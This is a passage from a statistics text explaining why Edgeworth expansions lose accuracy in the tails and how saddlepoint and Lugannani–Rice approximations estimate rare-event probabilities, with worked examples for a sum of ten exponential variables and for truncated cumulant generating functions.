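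### Why relative accuracy is lost

Consider only the highest power of z in each skewness term, and write $a=\lambda_3z^3/6$. Far out, Q(z) is close to φ(z)/z, so relative to the normal tail these terms are

$$1+a+\frac{a^2}{2}+\frac{a^3}{6}+\cdots$$

This is the Taylor series of $e^a$. Skewness changes the tail by a factor that is roughly exponential in z³, and the Edgeworth expansion replaces the exponential with its first few Taylor terms. That works when a is small. In the example a is 3.3 at the threshold 20, 27 at 30 and 90 at 40. At 30 the first three terms add up to 383, while $e^a$ is about 4 × 10¹¹. (The factor actually needed is only 56,000. The calculation overshoots because it leaves out the lower powers of z in the Hermite polynomials, which reduce the factor.)

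However many cumulants we use, the Edgeworth expansion fails far enough into the tail of S. As with Gram–Charlier, any fixed number of corrections only multiplies the normal density by a polynomial in z. To match the tail of S, that polynomial would have to grow as fast as $e^{z^2/2-\sqrt{10}\,z}$, which no polynomial does. The ratio of the estimate to the true value therefore goes to zero as z grows. The same holds for every distribution whose tail decays more slowly than a normal one.

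With lighter tails, the error can have the opposite sign. A sum of ten variables spread uniformly between 0 and 1 can't exceed 10, but the estimated density continues past 10.

### Negative probabilities

In the upper tail, negative skewness can make the estimate negative. With only the skewness correction, the estimate is $Q(z)+\varphi(z)\lambda_3(z^2-1)/6$. Since $Q(z)$ is less than $\varphi(z)/z$, it is negative whenever $|\lambda_3|\,z(z^2-1)$ exceeds 6.

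The mirror image −S has a skewness of −0.632, and its upper tail is the lower tail of S. Even with both corrections, the formula gives negative probabilities between 2.12 and 2.98 standard deviations above the mean of −S. It puts the probability that S falls below 2 at −0.0019, when the true value is 0.000046. Further out, the squared-skewness term, which is positive there whatever the sign of the skewness, makes the result positive again. The formula then gives a probability of 0.0004 that S is below zero, although S cannot be negative.

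The Edgeworth estimate can also be negative for a symmetric distribution if its excess kurtosis is negative. The sum of ten uniform variables has λ3 = 0 and λ4 = −0.12. Its probability of landing more than four standard deviations above the mean is 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, but the estimate is −3.1 × 10⁻⁶.

With two corrections, neither problem occurs in the far upper tail of S, because all three correction terms are positive there. The estimates at 30 and 40 are valid probabilities, so one cannot tell from their sign that they are far too small.

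### The best place to stop

The Edgeworth expansion is an *asymptotic* series, meaning that if the number of terms stays fixed, the error shrinks at the rate of the first omitted term as n grows. This differs from a convergent series, which can be brought as close to the right answer as one likes by adding terms. Sellentin, Jaffe and Heavens (2017), in *On the use of the Edgeworth expansion in cosmology I*, warn that users confuse the two kinds of series. When people say the expansion converges, they mean that it approaches a normal distribution as n grows.

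Kolassa (2006), in *Series Approximation Methods in Statistics*, illustrates the difference with Stirling's series for the gamma function,

$$\Gamma(n)\approx\sqrt{2\pi}\,n^{n-1/2}e^{-n}\left(1+\frac{1}{12n}+\frac{1}{288n^2}-\frac{139}{51840n^3}-\cdots\right).$$

For a fixed n, the error of the Edgeworth expansion falls as the first terms are added, then rises once there are too many. For example, the standardised sum of n exponentials has density $n^{n-1/2}e^{-n}/\Gamma(n)$ at its mean, so the Edgeworth expansion of the density there is φ(0) divided by Stirling's series, and its terms have the same sizes as Stirling's. The terms stop shrinking after about eight powers of 1/n when n = 1, and after about sixty when n = 10.

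Away from the mean, trouble can come much sooner. This table shows the Edgeworth estimate divided by the exact probability, for S and for a single exponential variable exceeding 4, which is three standard deviations above its mean:

| Highest cumulant used | S above 20 | S above 30 | One exponential above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.0005 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 0.006 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
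| 6 | 0.95 | 0.21 | −0.88 |
| 7 | 1.02 | 0.64 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.29 | −4.7 |

In the first column, the regrouping greatly reduces the error at 20. With ten cumulants, the Edgeworth estimate is within 1% of the truth, while the Gram–Charlier estimate is 37% too low. For the single exponential, the estimates swing more and more widely from the sixth cumulant on.

The common rule is to stop where the terms are smallest and use the first omitted term as a guide to the error. For the single exponential, the first correction, 0.012, is the smallest, and the next is 0.024. Stopping after the first gives 0.013, while the exact value is 0.018. The omitted term is larger than the estimate, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable. For S at 30, the corrections grow from the start, so following the rule means stopping at once, with an estimate 2,000 times too low. The later estimates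 in that column are much better, but someone without the exact answer could not tell which one to trust.

Blinnikov and Moessner tested the expansion on chi-squared distributions with 2, 5 and 20 degrees of freedom. The first is the distribution of twice a single exponential, and the last is the distribution of 2S. They judged the Edgeworth series better than the other two they compared, Gauss–Hermite and Gram–Charlier. With 2 degrees of freedom, it was useful only over a very small range, and with many terms it diverged like Gram–Charlier. Even so, the last term kept gave the correct order of the error. The results were much better with 5 and 20 degrees of freedom.

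They also applied it to the velocities that cosmic strings, hypothetical defects left over from the early universe, would give to matter. Increasing the number of strings per region, $n$, from one to ten reduced the estimated relative error by two orders of magnitude with four corrections and by five orders of magnitude with ten corrections. This is consistent with the theoretical rate of $n^{-N/2}$ for $N$ corrections.

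The ranking doesn't hold for every distribution. Pain and Poirier (2020), in *Analytical and numerical expressions for the number of atomic configurations*, counted the ways to distribute electrons among an atom's subshells. In their main comparison, Edgeworth was most accurate at order 10 and deteriorated rapidly beyond it, while Gram–Charlier kept improving and diverged only beyond order 56. They attribute this to the distribution, which is discrete and piecewise polynomial. It is also bounded, so it lacks the slowly decaying tail that hurts Gram–Charlier for S. Even at its best order, Edgeworth was poor at the edge of the distribution. It gave 1,222 configurations for a half-filled atom, where the true number is 1,217, but −0.5 for an empty one, where the true number is 1. The empty atom is the rare event in this problem because it accounts for only one of the 14,553 configurations.

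Sellentin and colleagues turned the stopping rule into a procedure. For each possible stopping point, they predict the error by integrating the sizes of the next even and odd terms over all values of the variable. They use both terms because the odd ones are zero for a symmetric distribution. In blind tests on histograms, the predicted error closely followed the actual error, and sometimes the best choice was the normal distribution with no corrections. But their error measure adds up absolute differences, so a tail with a total probability of one in a million hardly affects it. The procedure therefore finds the best stopping point for the bulk of the distribution, which may be a bad one for a rare event.

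One way to get a better tail is to expand around a distribution other than the normal. *Gravitational Evolution of the Large-Scale Probability Density Distribution* does this for the density of matter in the universe, using a gamma distribution, which has the exponential tails that perturbation theory predicts. For S, the method would be exact with only the mean and variance, because S has a gamma distribution. But the method depends on knowing in advance what kind of tail to expect, and four cumulants don't contain that information.

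## Saddlepoint approximation and the Lugannani–Rice formula

The saddlepoint approximation estimates a density or a tail probability from the cumulant generating function K(t). Because the Edgeworth expansion is accurate near the mean and poor far from it, the method first reweights the distribution so that the threshold becomes the mean. It then applies a normal approximation there and undoes the reweighting. H. E. Daniels introduced the method to statistics in 1954 with a formula for densities. The most common tail formula comes from Lugannani and Rice's *Saddle Point Approximation for the Distribution of the Sum of Independent Random Variables* (1980). In the ten-exponential example, the formula's error is about 0.1% or less at every threshold. However, it requires K(t) itself at values of t well away from zero, which a few cumulants do not determine.

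### Exponential tilting

Suppose X has density f and K(t) is finite at some t. *Exponential tilting* multiplies the density by $e^{ty}$ and rescales it so that the total probability is 1 again:

$$f_t(y)=e^{ty-K(t)}f(y).$$

A positive t shifts weight towards large values. Actuaries call this tilting the Esscher transform. The moment generating function of the tilted distribution is M(s + t)/M(t), so its CGF, as a function of s, is K(s + t) − K(t). Differentiating the CGF r times at s = 0 shows that the r-th cumulant is the r-th derivative of K at t, so the mean is K′(t) and the variance is K″(t).

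To make a threshold x the mean, we solve

$$K'(t)=x.$$

The solution is the *saddlepoint*. Since K″(t) is a variance, it is positive, so K′ always increases and there is at most one solution. It usually has to be found numerically. To compute a whole curve of probabilities, one can avoid root finding by choosing values of t and computing the threshold x = K′(t) for each, as Field and Ronchetti (1990) suggest in *Saddlepoint Approximations for the Mean*.

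For S, K(t) = −10 log(1 − t) and K′(t) = 10/(1 − t), so the saddlepoint is t = 1 − 10/x, which is 1/2 at the threshold x = 20. Tilting by 1/2 turns each exponential density $e^{-y}$ into $\tfrac12e^{-y/2}$, the exponential density with mean 2. The tilted S is the sum of ten such variables, so it has mean 20 and variance 40.

The weight has to be exponential because $e^{t(y_1+\cdots+y_n)}$ is a product of one factor per term. Tilting a sum of independent variables is therefore the same as tilting each one separately. The terms stay independent, and the central limit theorem and the Edgeworth expansion still apply to their sum.

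### Daniels's density formula

Undoing the tilt at y = x gives

$$f(x)=e^{K(t)-tx}f_t(x).$$

This is exact for every t. If t is the saddlepoint, x is the mean of $f_t$, and a normal density with variance K″(t) has height $1/\sqrt{2\pi K''(t)}$ at its mean. Daniels's formula follows:

$$f(x)\approx\frac{e^{K(t)-tx}}{\sqrt{2\pi K''(t)}}.$$

The Edgeworth expansion of $f_t$ shows how large the error is. At the mean the skewness correction vanishes, because $He_3(0)=0$. Since $He_4(0)=3$ and $He_6(0)=-15$, the next correction multiplies the formula by

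$$1+\frac{\lambda_4(t)}{8}-\frac{5\lambda_3(t)^2}{24},$$

where λ3(t) and λ4(t) are the skewness and excess kurtosis of the tilted distribution. For a sum of n terms both parts of this correction shrink like 1/n, so the relative error does too. Field and Ronchetti liken the method to using a low-order Taylor expansion at many points, where Edgeworth uses a high-order one at a single point.

There is also a derivation by complex integration, which explains the name. The density equals

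$$f(x)=\frac{1}{2\pi i}\int e^{K(s)-sx}\,ds$$

along a vertical line in the complex plane, and we may move the line so that it passes through the saddlepoint t. Along the real axis, the integrand is smallest at t. Along the vertical line, its size is greatest at t. The surface therefore has the shape of a saddle. Most of the integral comes from close to t, where the exponent is nearly quadratic, and integrating the quadratic gives Daniels's formula again. This technique, the method of steepest descent, goes back to Riemann and Debye.

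For S, the formula gives a constant times $x^9e^{-x}$. The true density is $x^9e^{-x}/9!$, so only the constant is wrong, and the estimate is 0.84% too high at every x. This is the error in Stirling's approximation to 9!. Multiplying by the correction factor, here 1 − 1/120, reduces the error to 0.004%. Rescaling the estimated density to integrate to 1 instead makes it exact in this example.

### The Chernoff bound and a first tail estimate

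Integrating the exact identity above x turns it into a formula for the tail probability. If Y has the tilted distribution,

$$P(X>x)=e^{K(t)-tx}\,E\!\left[e^{-t(Y-x)};\,Y>x\right],$$

where the average counts only outcomes with Y > x and treats the others as zero. For positive t, $e^{-t(Y-x)}$ is less than 1 on those outcomes, so the average is less than 1 and

$$P(X>x)\le e^{K(t)-tx}.$$

This is the *Chernoff bound*. It holds for every positive t at which K(t) is finite, and for x above the mean the saddlepoint gives the smallest bound. It uses no normal approximation, so it is a guaranteed upper bound, but it is loose. For S at 20 it gives 0.046, about nine times the true probability, and at 40 it gives 25 times the true probability. In Durisi and Lancho's plot for 100 gamma variables, the Chernoff curve falls at the right rate but stays above the exact one.

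Treating Y as normal with mean x and variance K″(t) gives an estimate instead of a bound. The average is then $e^{u^2/2}Q(u)$, where $u=t\sqrt{K''(t)}$. At 20 the estimate is 5.40 × 10⁻³, which is 8% too high. Durisi and Lancho add the Edgeworth skewness term for the tilted distribution, which brings the estimate to 4.994 × 10⁻³, within 0.03% of the exact value.

### The Lugannani–Rice formula

Lugannani and Rice reached a more compact formula by complex integration. (The two routes agree for the density but lead to different tail formulas, as Daniels noted according to *Saddlepoint methods in portfolio theory* (2012).) They start from

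$$P(X>x)=\frac{1}{2\pi i}\int_{c-i\infty}^{c+i\infty}e^{K(s)-sx}\,\frac{ds}{s},\qquad c>0.$$

The factor 1/s is infinite at s = 0. When x is close to the mean, the saddlepoint is close to zero, and 1/s changes too quickly there for the usual approximation to work.

The remedy is to separate out the infinite part and integrate it exactly. Kato, Sekine and Yoshikawa (2013), in *Order Estimates for the Exact Lugannani–Rice Expansion*, give a clear version of the steps. First replace s by a variable v that makes the exponent exactly quadratic:

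$$\tfrac12v^2-wv=K(s)-sx.$$

The left side has its minimum, $-w^2/2$, at v = w. Matching this to the minimum on the right, K(t) − tx, fixes w. In the new variable, ds/s becomes (1/v + g(v)) dv, where g stays finite at zero. The 1/v part integrates to exactly Q(w), the normal tail probability beyond w. For the other part, replace g(v) by its value at the saddlepoint, which is 1/u − 1/w. The remaining integral is φ(w), so

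$$P(X>x)\approx Q(w)+\varphi(w)\left(\frac1u-\frac1w\right),$$

$$w=\pm\sqrt{2\,(tx-K(t))},\qquad u=t\sqrt{K''(t)},$$

where w has the same sign as t.

The first term is a normal tail probability with the threshold moved. It uses w in place of z, the number of standard deviations above the mean, where w is chosen so that $e^{-w^2/2}$ equals the Chernoff bound. For S at 40, z is 9.49 but w is 5.68, and Q(5.68) is 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, which is within a factor of two of the true probability. The second term removes most of the remaining error. If X is normal, w = u = z, so the second term is zero and the formula is exact.

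At 20, the quantities are t = 0.5, K(t) = 6.931 and K″(t) = 40. They give w = 2.477 and u = 3.162, so the first term is 0.006619 and the second is −0.001622. Their sum is 4.997 × 10⁻³. The same calculation at the other thresholds gives:

| Threshold | Exact probability | Chernoff bound | Tilted normal | Lugannani–Rice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45793 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45795 |
| 20 | 4.995 × 10⁻³ | 4.65 × 10⁻² | 5.40 × 10⁻³ | 4.997 × 10⁻³ |
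| 30 | 7.122 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.50 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.127 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 40 | 3.926 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.81 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.08 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.930 × 10⁻⁹ |

The Lugannani–Rice formula has errors of 0.04% at 20, 0.07% at 30 and 0.10% at 40. The Edgeworth estimate with both corrections was too low by a factor of 840 million at 40.

The first row needs separate treatment. At the mean, t, u and w are all zero, and the formula asks for the difference of two infinite numbers. The difference has a finite limit, −λ3/6, so the estimate at the mean is

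$$P(X>\kappa_1)\approx\frac12-\frac{\lambda_3}{6\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

This limit agrees with the Edgeworth expansion at the mean. Very close to the mean, 1/u and 1/w are huge and almost equal, so subtracting them loses precision, and software should switch to the limit.

The formula is the start of an asymptotic series, whose next term uses the skewness and kurtosis of the tilted distribution. For S at 20, that term cuts the error from 0.04% to 0.003%. As with the Edgeworth series, adding more terms does not always help. Lugannani and Rice tested the series on the sum of four variables uniform on [−1, 1], which exceeds 3.2 with probability 1.07 × 10⁻³. They stopped at the smallest term, which left an error of about 0.5%. Part of that error came from an exponentially small contribution to the integral that no number of terms can capture.

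Lugannani and Rice conjectured that integrating Daniels's density numerically would give errors of the same order as their own series. Tsao (1995), in *Asymptotic and Numerical Methods for Approximating Distributions*, found that this is true except at the mean, where the Lugannani–Rice series does better. Tsao also proved that differentiating the full Lugannani–Rice series gives Daniels's series.

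### A less flattering example

S is an unusually easy case because it has a gamma distribution, and tilting a gamma distribution changes only its scale. The tilted S has skewness 0.632 and excess kurtosis 0.6 at every threshold, so the normal approximation to it is as good at 40 as at 20. Daniels proved that the density formula is exact, or wrong by only a constant factor, for just three distributions: the normal, the gamma and the inverse normal (also called inverse Gaussian).

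The mean of five variables distributed uniformly between −1 and 1 is a fairer test, because tilting changes the shape of its distribution. Field and Ronchetti published the exact and Lugannani–Rice values below. The last column gives the Edgeworth estimate from four cumulants, with λ3 = 0 and λ4 = −0.24.

| Threshold | Exact probability | Lugannani–Rice | Relative error | Edgeworth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
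| 0.2 | 0.2250 | 0.2249 | −0.03% | 0.2248 |
| 0.4 | 0.06198 | 0.06184 | −0.23% | 0.06178 |
| 0.6 | 8.333 × 10⁻³ | 8.237 × 10⁻³ | −1.15% | 8.57 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.8 | 2.604 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.549 × 10⁻⁴ | −2.13% | 3.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.9 | 8.138 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.078 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.73% | −4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The Lugannani–Rice errors are larger than those for S, but they stay below 3% and shrink towards the end of the range. The errors in Daniels's density formula behave similarly. In Tsao's figures for the same mean, the formula is 3.1% too high at 0.1 and 1.7% too high at 0.9.

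The central limit theorem doesn't help with a single variable. Field and Ronchetti tested the tail formula on several such cases. Its error was up to about 10% for one uniform variable and reached 30% for the density 1 + cos 4πx between 0 and 1, which has several peaks. For a sum of exponentials in which the number of terms is a Poisson variable, the error stayed near 0.4%. For the probability that a single exponential variable exceeds 4, where the Edgeworth estimates swung ever more widely, the Lugannani–Rice formula gives 0.01847, compared with the exact value of 0.01832.

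### What the relative-error theorems guarantee

Suppose we want the probability that the average of n independent copies of a random variable exceeds a fixed value a. The distance from the mean to a, measured in standard deviations of the average, grows in proportion to √n. Under suitable conditions, both Daniels's formula and the Lugannani–Rice formula have a relative error of at most C/n for some constant C, whereas the Edgeworth guarantee covers only absolute error. If C were 1 and n were 10, either of the first two estimates could be wrong by up to 10% of the true probability, whether that probability is one in ten or one in a billion.

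Tsao proves that, for the density, the same constant C works for every a in any closed interval strictly inside the variable's range, as long as saddlepoints exist there. The conditions are mild. The variable needs a continuous density that tends to zero at an infinite end of its range and does not blow up too fast at a finite one. Extending the result to the ends of the range takes further analysis. Daniels studied four classes of densities for this purpose, and Jensen (1988), in *Uniform saddlepoint approximations*, extended the analysis to tail probabilities as the threshold goes to infinity.

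For a single variable, n cannot grow, so a different property is useful, called *tail exactness*, which means that the ratio of the approximation to the true density approaches a constant far out in the tail. *Extreme value theory for singular subspace estimation in the matrix denoising model* (2025) relies on this property and notes that it does not guarantee accuracy near the mean. Applications in finance often use the Lugannani–Rice formula with n = 1 anyway. Kato and colleagues justify this for variables that are close to normal in the sense that the r-th cumulant shrinks like $\varepsilon^{r-2}$ as some parameter ε goes to zero. The second term of the formula then shrinks like ε and the later ones at least as fast as ε³.

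None of this determines how large C is, though one can calculate a bound in particular cases. Lugannani and Rice did so for the probability that the sum of five exponentials exceeds 10, which is 0.02925. Their bound on the error was 2.65 × 10⁻⁵ and the actual error was 2.18 × 10⁻⁵, but the calculation requires following a path through the complex plane and assumes that K is known. *Saddlepoint approximations for plug-in resampling* (2024) proves a more general bound for finite n. This bound grows as the threshold moves further into the tail, and at a fixed number of standard deviations it shrinks only as 1/√n. Rigorous results of this kind are scarcer than one might expect. *The saddlepoint approximation for averages of conditionally independent random variables* (2024) notes that authors often claim small relative errors informally, while their formal bounds are on absolute error.

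### When there is no saddlepoint

Tilting upwards requires $E[e^{tX}]$ to be finite for some positive $t$. For a lognormal or Student's t variable, it is infinite for every positive $t$, so no tilt can raise the mean to a high threshold. The method therefore cannot be used for the upper tail, and the Chernoff bound fails for the same reason. The method still works for the lower tail of a lognormal, because $E[e^{tX}]$ is finite for negative $t$.

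A saddlepoint can also fail to exist when the moment generating function is finite for some positive t. Consider a positive variable with density proportional to $e^{-v}/(1+v)^4$. The largest tilt for which the density still has a finite integral is t = 1, which gives the density $3/(1+v)^4$, with mean 1/2. No tilt gives a higher mean, so the average of n such variables has no saddlepoint for any threshold above 1/2. Lugannani and Rice describe a family of densities with this problem. If a variable is bounded, or its tails fall faster than every exponential, a saddlepoint exists at every threshold strictly inside its range.

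### Lattice variables and other repairs

For lattice variables, the threshold again moves halfway between lattice points, and Kolassa and Li also replace t in u by 2 sinh(t/2). Daniels had already covered the lattice case in *Tail Probability Approximations* (1987). In the earlier example of at least 60 heads in 100 tosses, these two adjustments give w = 1.906 and u = 1.9. The estimate is 0.02844, which matches the exact probability to four significant digits. Leaving t unchanged in u gives 0.0287, an error of 0.7%.

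The formula can also give values below 0 or above 1. *SINR Outage Evaluation in Cellular Networks* (2017) reports that this happens for very skewed or heavy-tailed distributions, although Tsao had not met a numerical example. One repair, due to Ole Barndorff-Nielsen, puts the correction inside the normal tail function:

$$P(X>x)\approx Q\!\left(w+\frac1w\log\frac uw\right).$$

This always lies between 0 and 1. For S at 20, it gives 5.000 × 10⁻³, which is 0.09% too high. Wood, Booth and Butler proposed another fix, which replaces the normal distribution in the derivation with one closer in shape to the distribution of X. *SINR Outage Evaluation in Cellular Networks* uses the normal inverse Gaussian distribution for this.

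More generally, the method's accuracy depends on how well a normal distribution approximates the tilted distribution. Near the end of a bounded range, the normal approximation can fail even for large n. For example, if the rare event is a coin landing heads on almost every toss, the number of tails under the tilted distribution is approximately Poisson with a small mean, which is far from normal. Jin and Robinson (1999), in *Saddlepoint Approximation near the Endpoints of the Support*, use non-normal limits in such cases. Tilting can also produce two well-separated peaks when X has a rare mode, a case covered in a later section.

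### Cumulants at the saddlepoint

The Edgeworth expansion uses the derivatives of K at zero, which are the cumulants of X. The saddlepoint formulas use K(t) and the derivatives of K at t, which are the cumulants of the tilted distribution. For S at 40, they use K(0.75) and K″(0.75). We could compute these because we know all the cumulants of S, and the series Σ κₙtⁿ/n! sums to −10 log(1 − t).

Four tracked cumulants give only the first four terms of K's Taylor series at zero. Many distributions share those terms but have different values of K(0.75), which is infinite for some of them. One can carry out the same steps with the truncated CGF, the polynomial obtained by setting the untracked cumulants to zero. But the relative-error theorems assume the true K, and the Chernoff formula may not give an upper bound when it uses the polynomial instead.

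## Saddlepoint estimates when only a few cumulants are known

To use the saddlepoint formulas with only a few cumulants, Easton and Ronchetti (1986), in *General Saddlepoint Approximations with Applications to L Statistics*, proposed treating the start of K's Taylor series as if it were the whole function. With four tracked cumulants, the truncated CGF is

$$K_4(t)=\kappa_1t+\frac{\kappa_2t^2}{2}+\frac{\kappa_3t^3}{6}+\frac{\kappa_4t^4}{24}.$$

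The saddlepoint equation and the Lugannani–Rice formula are then the same as before, with $K_4$ in place of $K$. No distribution has the fourth as its last nonzero cumulant, so the calculation does not correspond to a tilted distribution.

Easton and Ronchetti wanted to estimate the densities of statistics computed from small samples, such as the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest observations before averaging. The CGF of such a statistic usually can't be derived, but one can often approximate its first four cumulants. Easton and Ronchetti found the densities estimated from these cumulants accurate even in very small samples. *General Saddlepoint Approximations of Marginal Densities and Tail Probabilities* (Gatto and Ronchetti, 1996) also covered tail probabilities.

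Jiang, La Vecchia and colleagues (2020), in *Saddlepoint approximations for spatial panel data models*, apply the method to data from places that influence their neighbours. They approximate an estimator of that influence by an average over pairs of observations, work out its first four cumulants and use the polynomial. In one simulation of 24 places with no influence between them, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 11.72% of the time with the normal approximation, 7.36% with Edgeworth and 5.70% with the saddlepoint. The saddlepoint was clearly more accurate, but an event with a 5% probability is not very rare.

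### The ten-exponential example

For S the polynomial is $10t+5t^2+\tfrac{10}{3}t^3+\tfrac52t^4$, and the saddlepoint equation becomes

$$t+t^2+t^3=\frac{x-10}{10}.$$

At the threshold 20, the right side is 1 and the root is t = 0.544, whereas the true saddlepoint is 0.5. At this root, the polynomial is 7.669 and its second derivative is 29.74, which give w = 2.532 and u = 2.965. The two terms of the Lugannani–Rice formula are 0.005676 and −0.000934. They sum to 4.74 × 10⁻³, which is about 5% too low.

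| Threshold | Exact probability | Edgeworth, four cumulants | Truncated saddlepoint | Exact ÷ truncated saddlepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45793 | 0.45795 | 0.45795 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 4.995 × 10⁻³ | 5.53 × 10⁻³ | 4.74 × 10⁻³ | 1.05 |
| 30 | 7.12 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 |
| 40 | 3.93 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 17 |

At 30, the Edgeworth estimate is too low by a factor of 164 and the truncated saddlepoint estimate by a factor of only 2.5, although both use the same four cumulants.

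The methods differ because, although both truncate the CGF in the exponent, Edgeworth also replaces the exponential of the skewness and kurtosis terms with a polynomial. Its exponent therefore stays at $-(x-10)^2/20$, which is −45 at the threshold 40. The saddlepoint method keeps those terms in the exponent, so at 40 its exponent $K_4(t)-tx$ is −19.2, compared with −16.1 for the true K.

An error of 3 in the exponent still changes the probability by a factor of about 20, and the error grows with the threshold. For large x, the truncated estimate falls roughly like $e^{-0.35x^{4/3}}$, while the true tail falls like $e^{-x}$ times a power of x. If the highest tracked cumulant $\kappa_r$ is positive, the power of x in the estimate's exponent is r/(r − 1). This power is 2 for the normal approximation, 3/2 with three cumulants and 4/3 with four, so each extra cumulant brings the estimate closer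 to an exponential tail.

For the upper tail of S, more cumulants do help. This table shows the estimate divided by the exact probability:

| Highest cumulant used | Threshold 20 | Threshold 30 | Threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 0.16 | 0.00002 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The improvement is steady because the Taylor series of K converges for t between −1 and 1, and the true saddlepoints at these thresholds (0.5, 0.67 and 0.75) are within that range. In the lower tail, the true saddlepoint is less than −1 for thresholds below 5, so the series diverges there. With four cumulants, the estimated probability that S is below 1 is 6.9 × 10⁻⁴, about 6,000 times too high.

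### A saddlepoint where the true CGF is infinite

At the threshold 40, the root of the truncated equation is exactly t = 1, where the true CGF, −10 log(1 − t), is infinite. Tilting S by t = 1 would multiply its density, which is proportional to $x^9e^{-x}$, by $e^x$. The product is proportional to $x^9$, which has no finite integral, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist.

At t = 1 the polynomial has the finite value $10(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14)=20.8$, the sum of the first four terms of a divergent series, so it does not approximate K(1). The calculation gives no sign of this problem. The estimate is still within a factor of 17 because the true saddlepoint, 0.75, is not far from 1, but someone with only four cumulants couldn't know that.

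The Chernoff bound is also no longer guaranteed to hold when it is computed from the truncated K. At the threshold 50, it is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the true probability is 1.26 × 10⁻¹², about 13 times as large.

### When the saddlepoint equation has several roots or none

A true CGF gives at most one saddlepoint for each threshold, because its second derivative, a variance, is always positive. The polynomial's need not be. In units where the mean is 0 and the variance is 1,

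$$K_4''(t)=1+\lambda_3t+\frac{\lambda_4t^2}{2}.$$

For a distribution with some skewness or excess kurtosis, this is positive at every t only if $\lambda_3^2<2\lambda_4$. S satisfies this condition, since $\lambda_3^2=0.4$ and $2\lambda_4=1.2$.

Any distribution with negative excess kurtosis violates it. As t increases from zero, $K_4'(t)$ then rises to a maximum and falls again. A threshold just below the maximum has several roots, of which only the one nearest zero has a positive "variance". A threshold above the maximum has no usable root. If the skewness is zero, the highest threshold with an estimate is

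$$\frac23\sqrt{\frac{2}{|\lambda_4|}}$$

standard deviations above the mean.

For the mean of five variables distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, λ3 = 0 and λ4 = −0.24, so the saddlepoint equation is $t-0.04t^3=z$, where z is the threshold in standard deviations. At the threshold 0.4, z is 1.549 and the roots are 1.77, 3.87 and −5.64. At the last two, $K_4''$ is negative, so u would be imaginary. The first root gives an estimate of 0.0651 for the probability that the mean exceeds 0.4, which is 5% too high.

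The maximum is at z = 1.92, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.497. The method therefore gives no estimate at 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9, even though the true probability at 0.6 is 8.3 × 10⁻³. With the true CGF, the error was below 3% at all three thresholds, and even Edgeworth was only 3% too high at 0.6.

Positive excess kurtosis doesn't always prevent the problem. If $\lambda_3^2$ is larger than $2\lambda_4$, $K_4''$ is negative over a range of $t$ on the side opposite the longer tail, and the saddlepoint equation has three roots for some thresholds on that side.

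With only three cumulants, the problem occurs for every skewed distribution. The saddlepoint equation is then a quadratic, $t+\lambda_3t^2/2=z$, which has no real solution when $1+2\lambda_3z$ is negative. This excludes all values of S below 7.5, which have a total probability of 22%. *Application of the Simple Saddlepoint Approximation to Estimate Probability Distributions* (Demaso, Hernández and colleagues, 2011) used a density based on mean, variance and skewness to find the range of habitat suitable for bobwhite nests. The bounds were biologically comparable to those from another method, but this tested only the bulk of a distribution, where three cumulants are most likely to be enough.

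### Wang's modification and its cost

Wang (1992), in *General saddlepoint approximations in the bootstrap*, modified Easton and Ronchetti's polynomial to avoid these failures. The modification leaves the mean and variance terms alone and shrinks the others as t grows. In standard units,

$$K_b(t)=\frac{t^2}{2}+\left(\frac{\lambda_3t^3}{6}+\frac{\lambda_4t^4}{24}\right)e^{-b^2t^2/2},$$

with b large enough to make the function convex. The first four derivatives at zero are unchanged, so the function still matches all four cumulants. For large t it is almost exactly the CGF of a normal distribution, so every threshold has a saddlepoint.

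But this also makes the far tail nearly normal, whatever the skewness and kurtosis are. For the mean of five uniform variables, b = 1/2 is enough. The method now gives an estimate at 0.8, but that estimate, 6.6 × 10⁻⁴, is about 2.5 times too high, while the Edgeworth estimate was only 16% too high. For S, the unmodified polynomial is already convex, and applying the modification anyway, with b = 1/2, lowers the estimate at 30 from 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The lower estimate is 47,000 times too low and hardly better than the normal approximation.

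Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues (2016), in *An Extended Empirical Saddlepoint Approximation for Intractable Likelihoods*, use a related repair when K is estimated from simulated samples. The derivative of their estimated CGF is a weighted average of the sample values, so it can't exceed the largest sample, and thresholds beyond that have no saddlepoint. They therefore mix in the CGF of a normal distribution, with a weight that approaches 1 far from the mean. They want to give an implausible observation a low likelihood instead of an undefined one. A roughly normal tail is good enough for that, but it would be a poor basis for estimating a probability of one in a million.

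### Truncated saddlepoints in population models

Models of animal populations often supply only a few cumulants. When births and deaths depend on the size of the population, the equation for each cumulant involves higher ones, and modelers usually close the system by setting those above a chosen order to zero. The saddlepoint method can then approximate the distribution of population sizes from the remaining cumulants. In *On stochastic logistic population growth models with immigration and multiple births*, Matis and Kiffe (2006) use both techniques for populations with limited room to grow.

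Gillespie and Renshaw (2007), in *An improved saddlepoint approximation*, consider the saddlepoint the only realistic way to build a distribution from three or more moments without assuming a family. They also report that it doesn't always cover the full range of the variable, and that Wang's scaling can produce inaccurate and aberrant results. They propose three alternatives:

- carry the inversion of the CGF to second order;
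- give the higher cumulants a plausible pattern instead of setting them to zero;
- change the target cumulants slightly, using a numerical search to find the best values.

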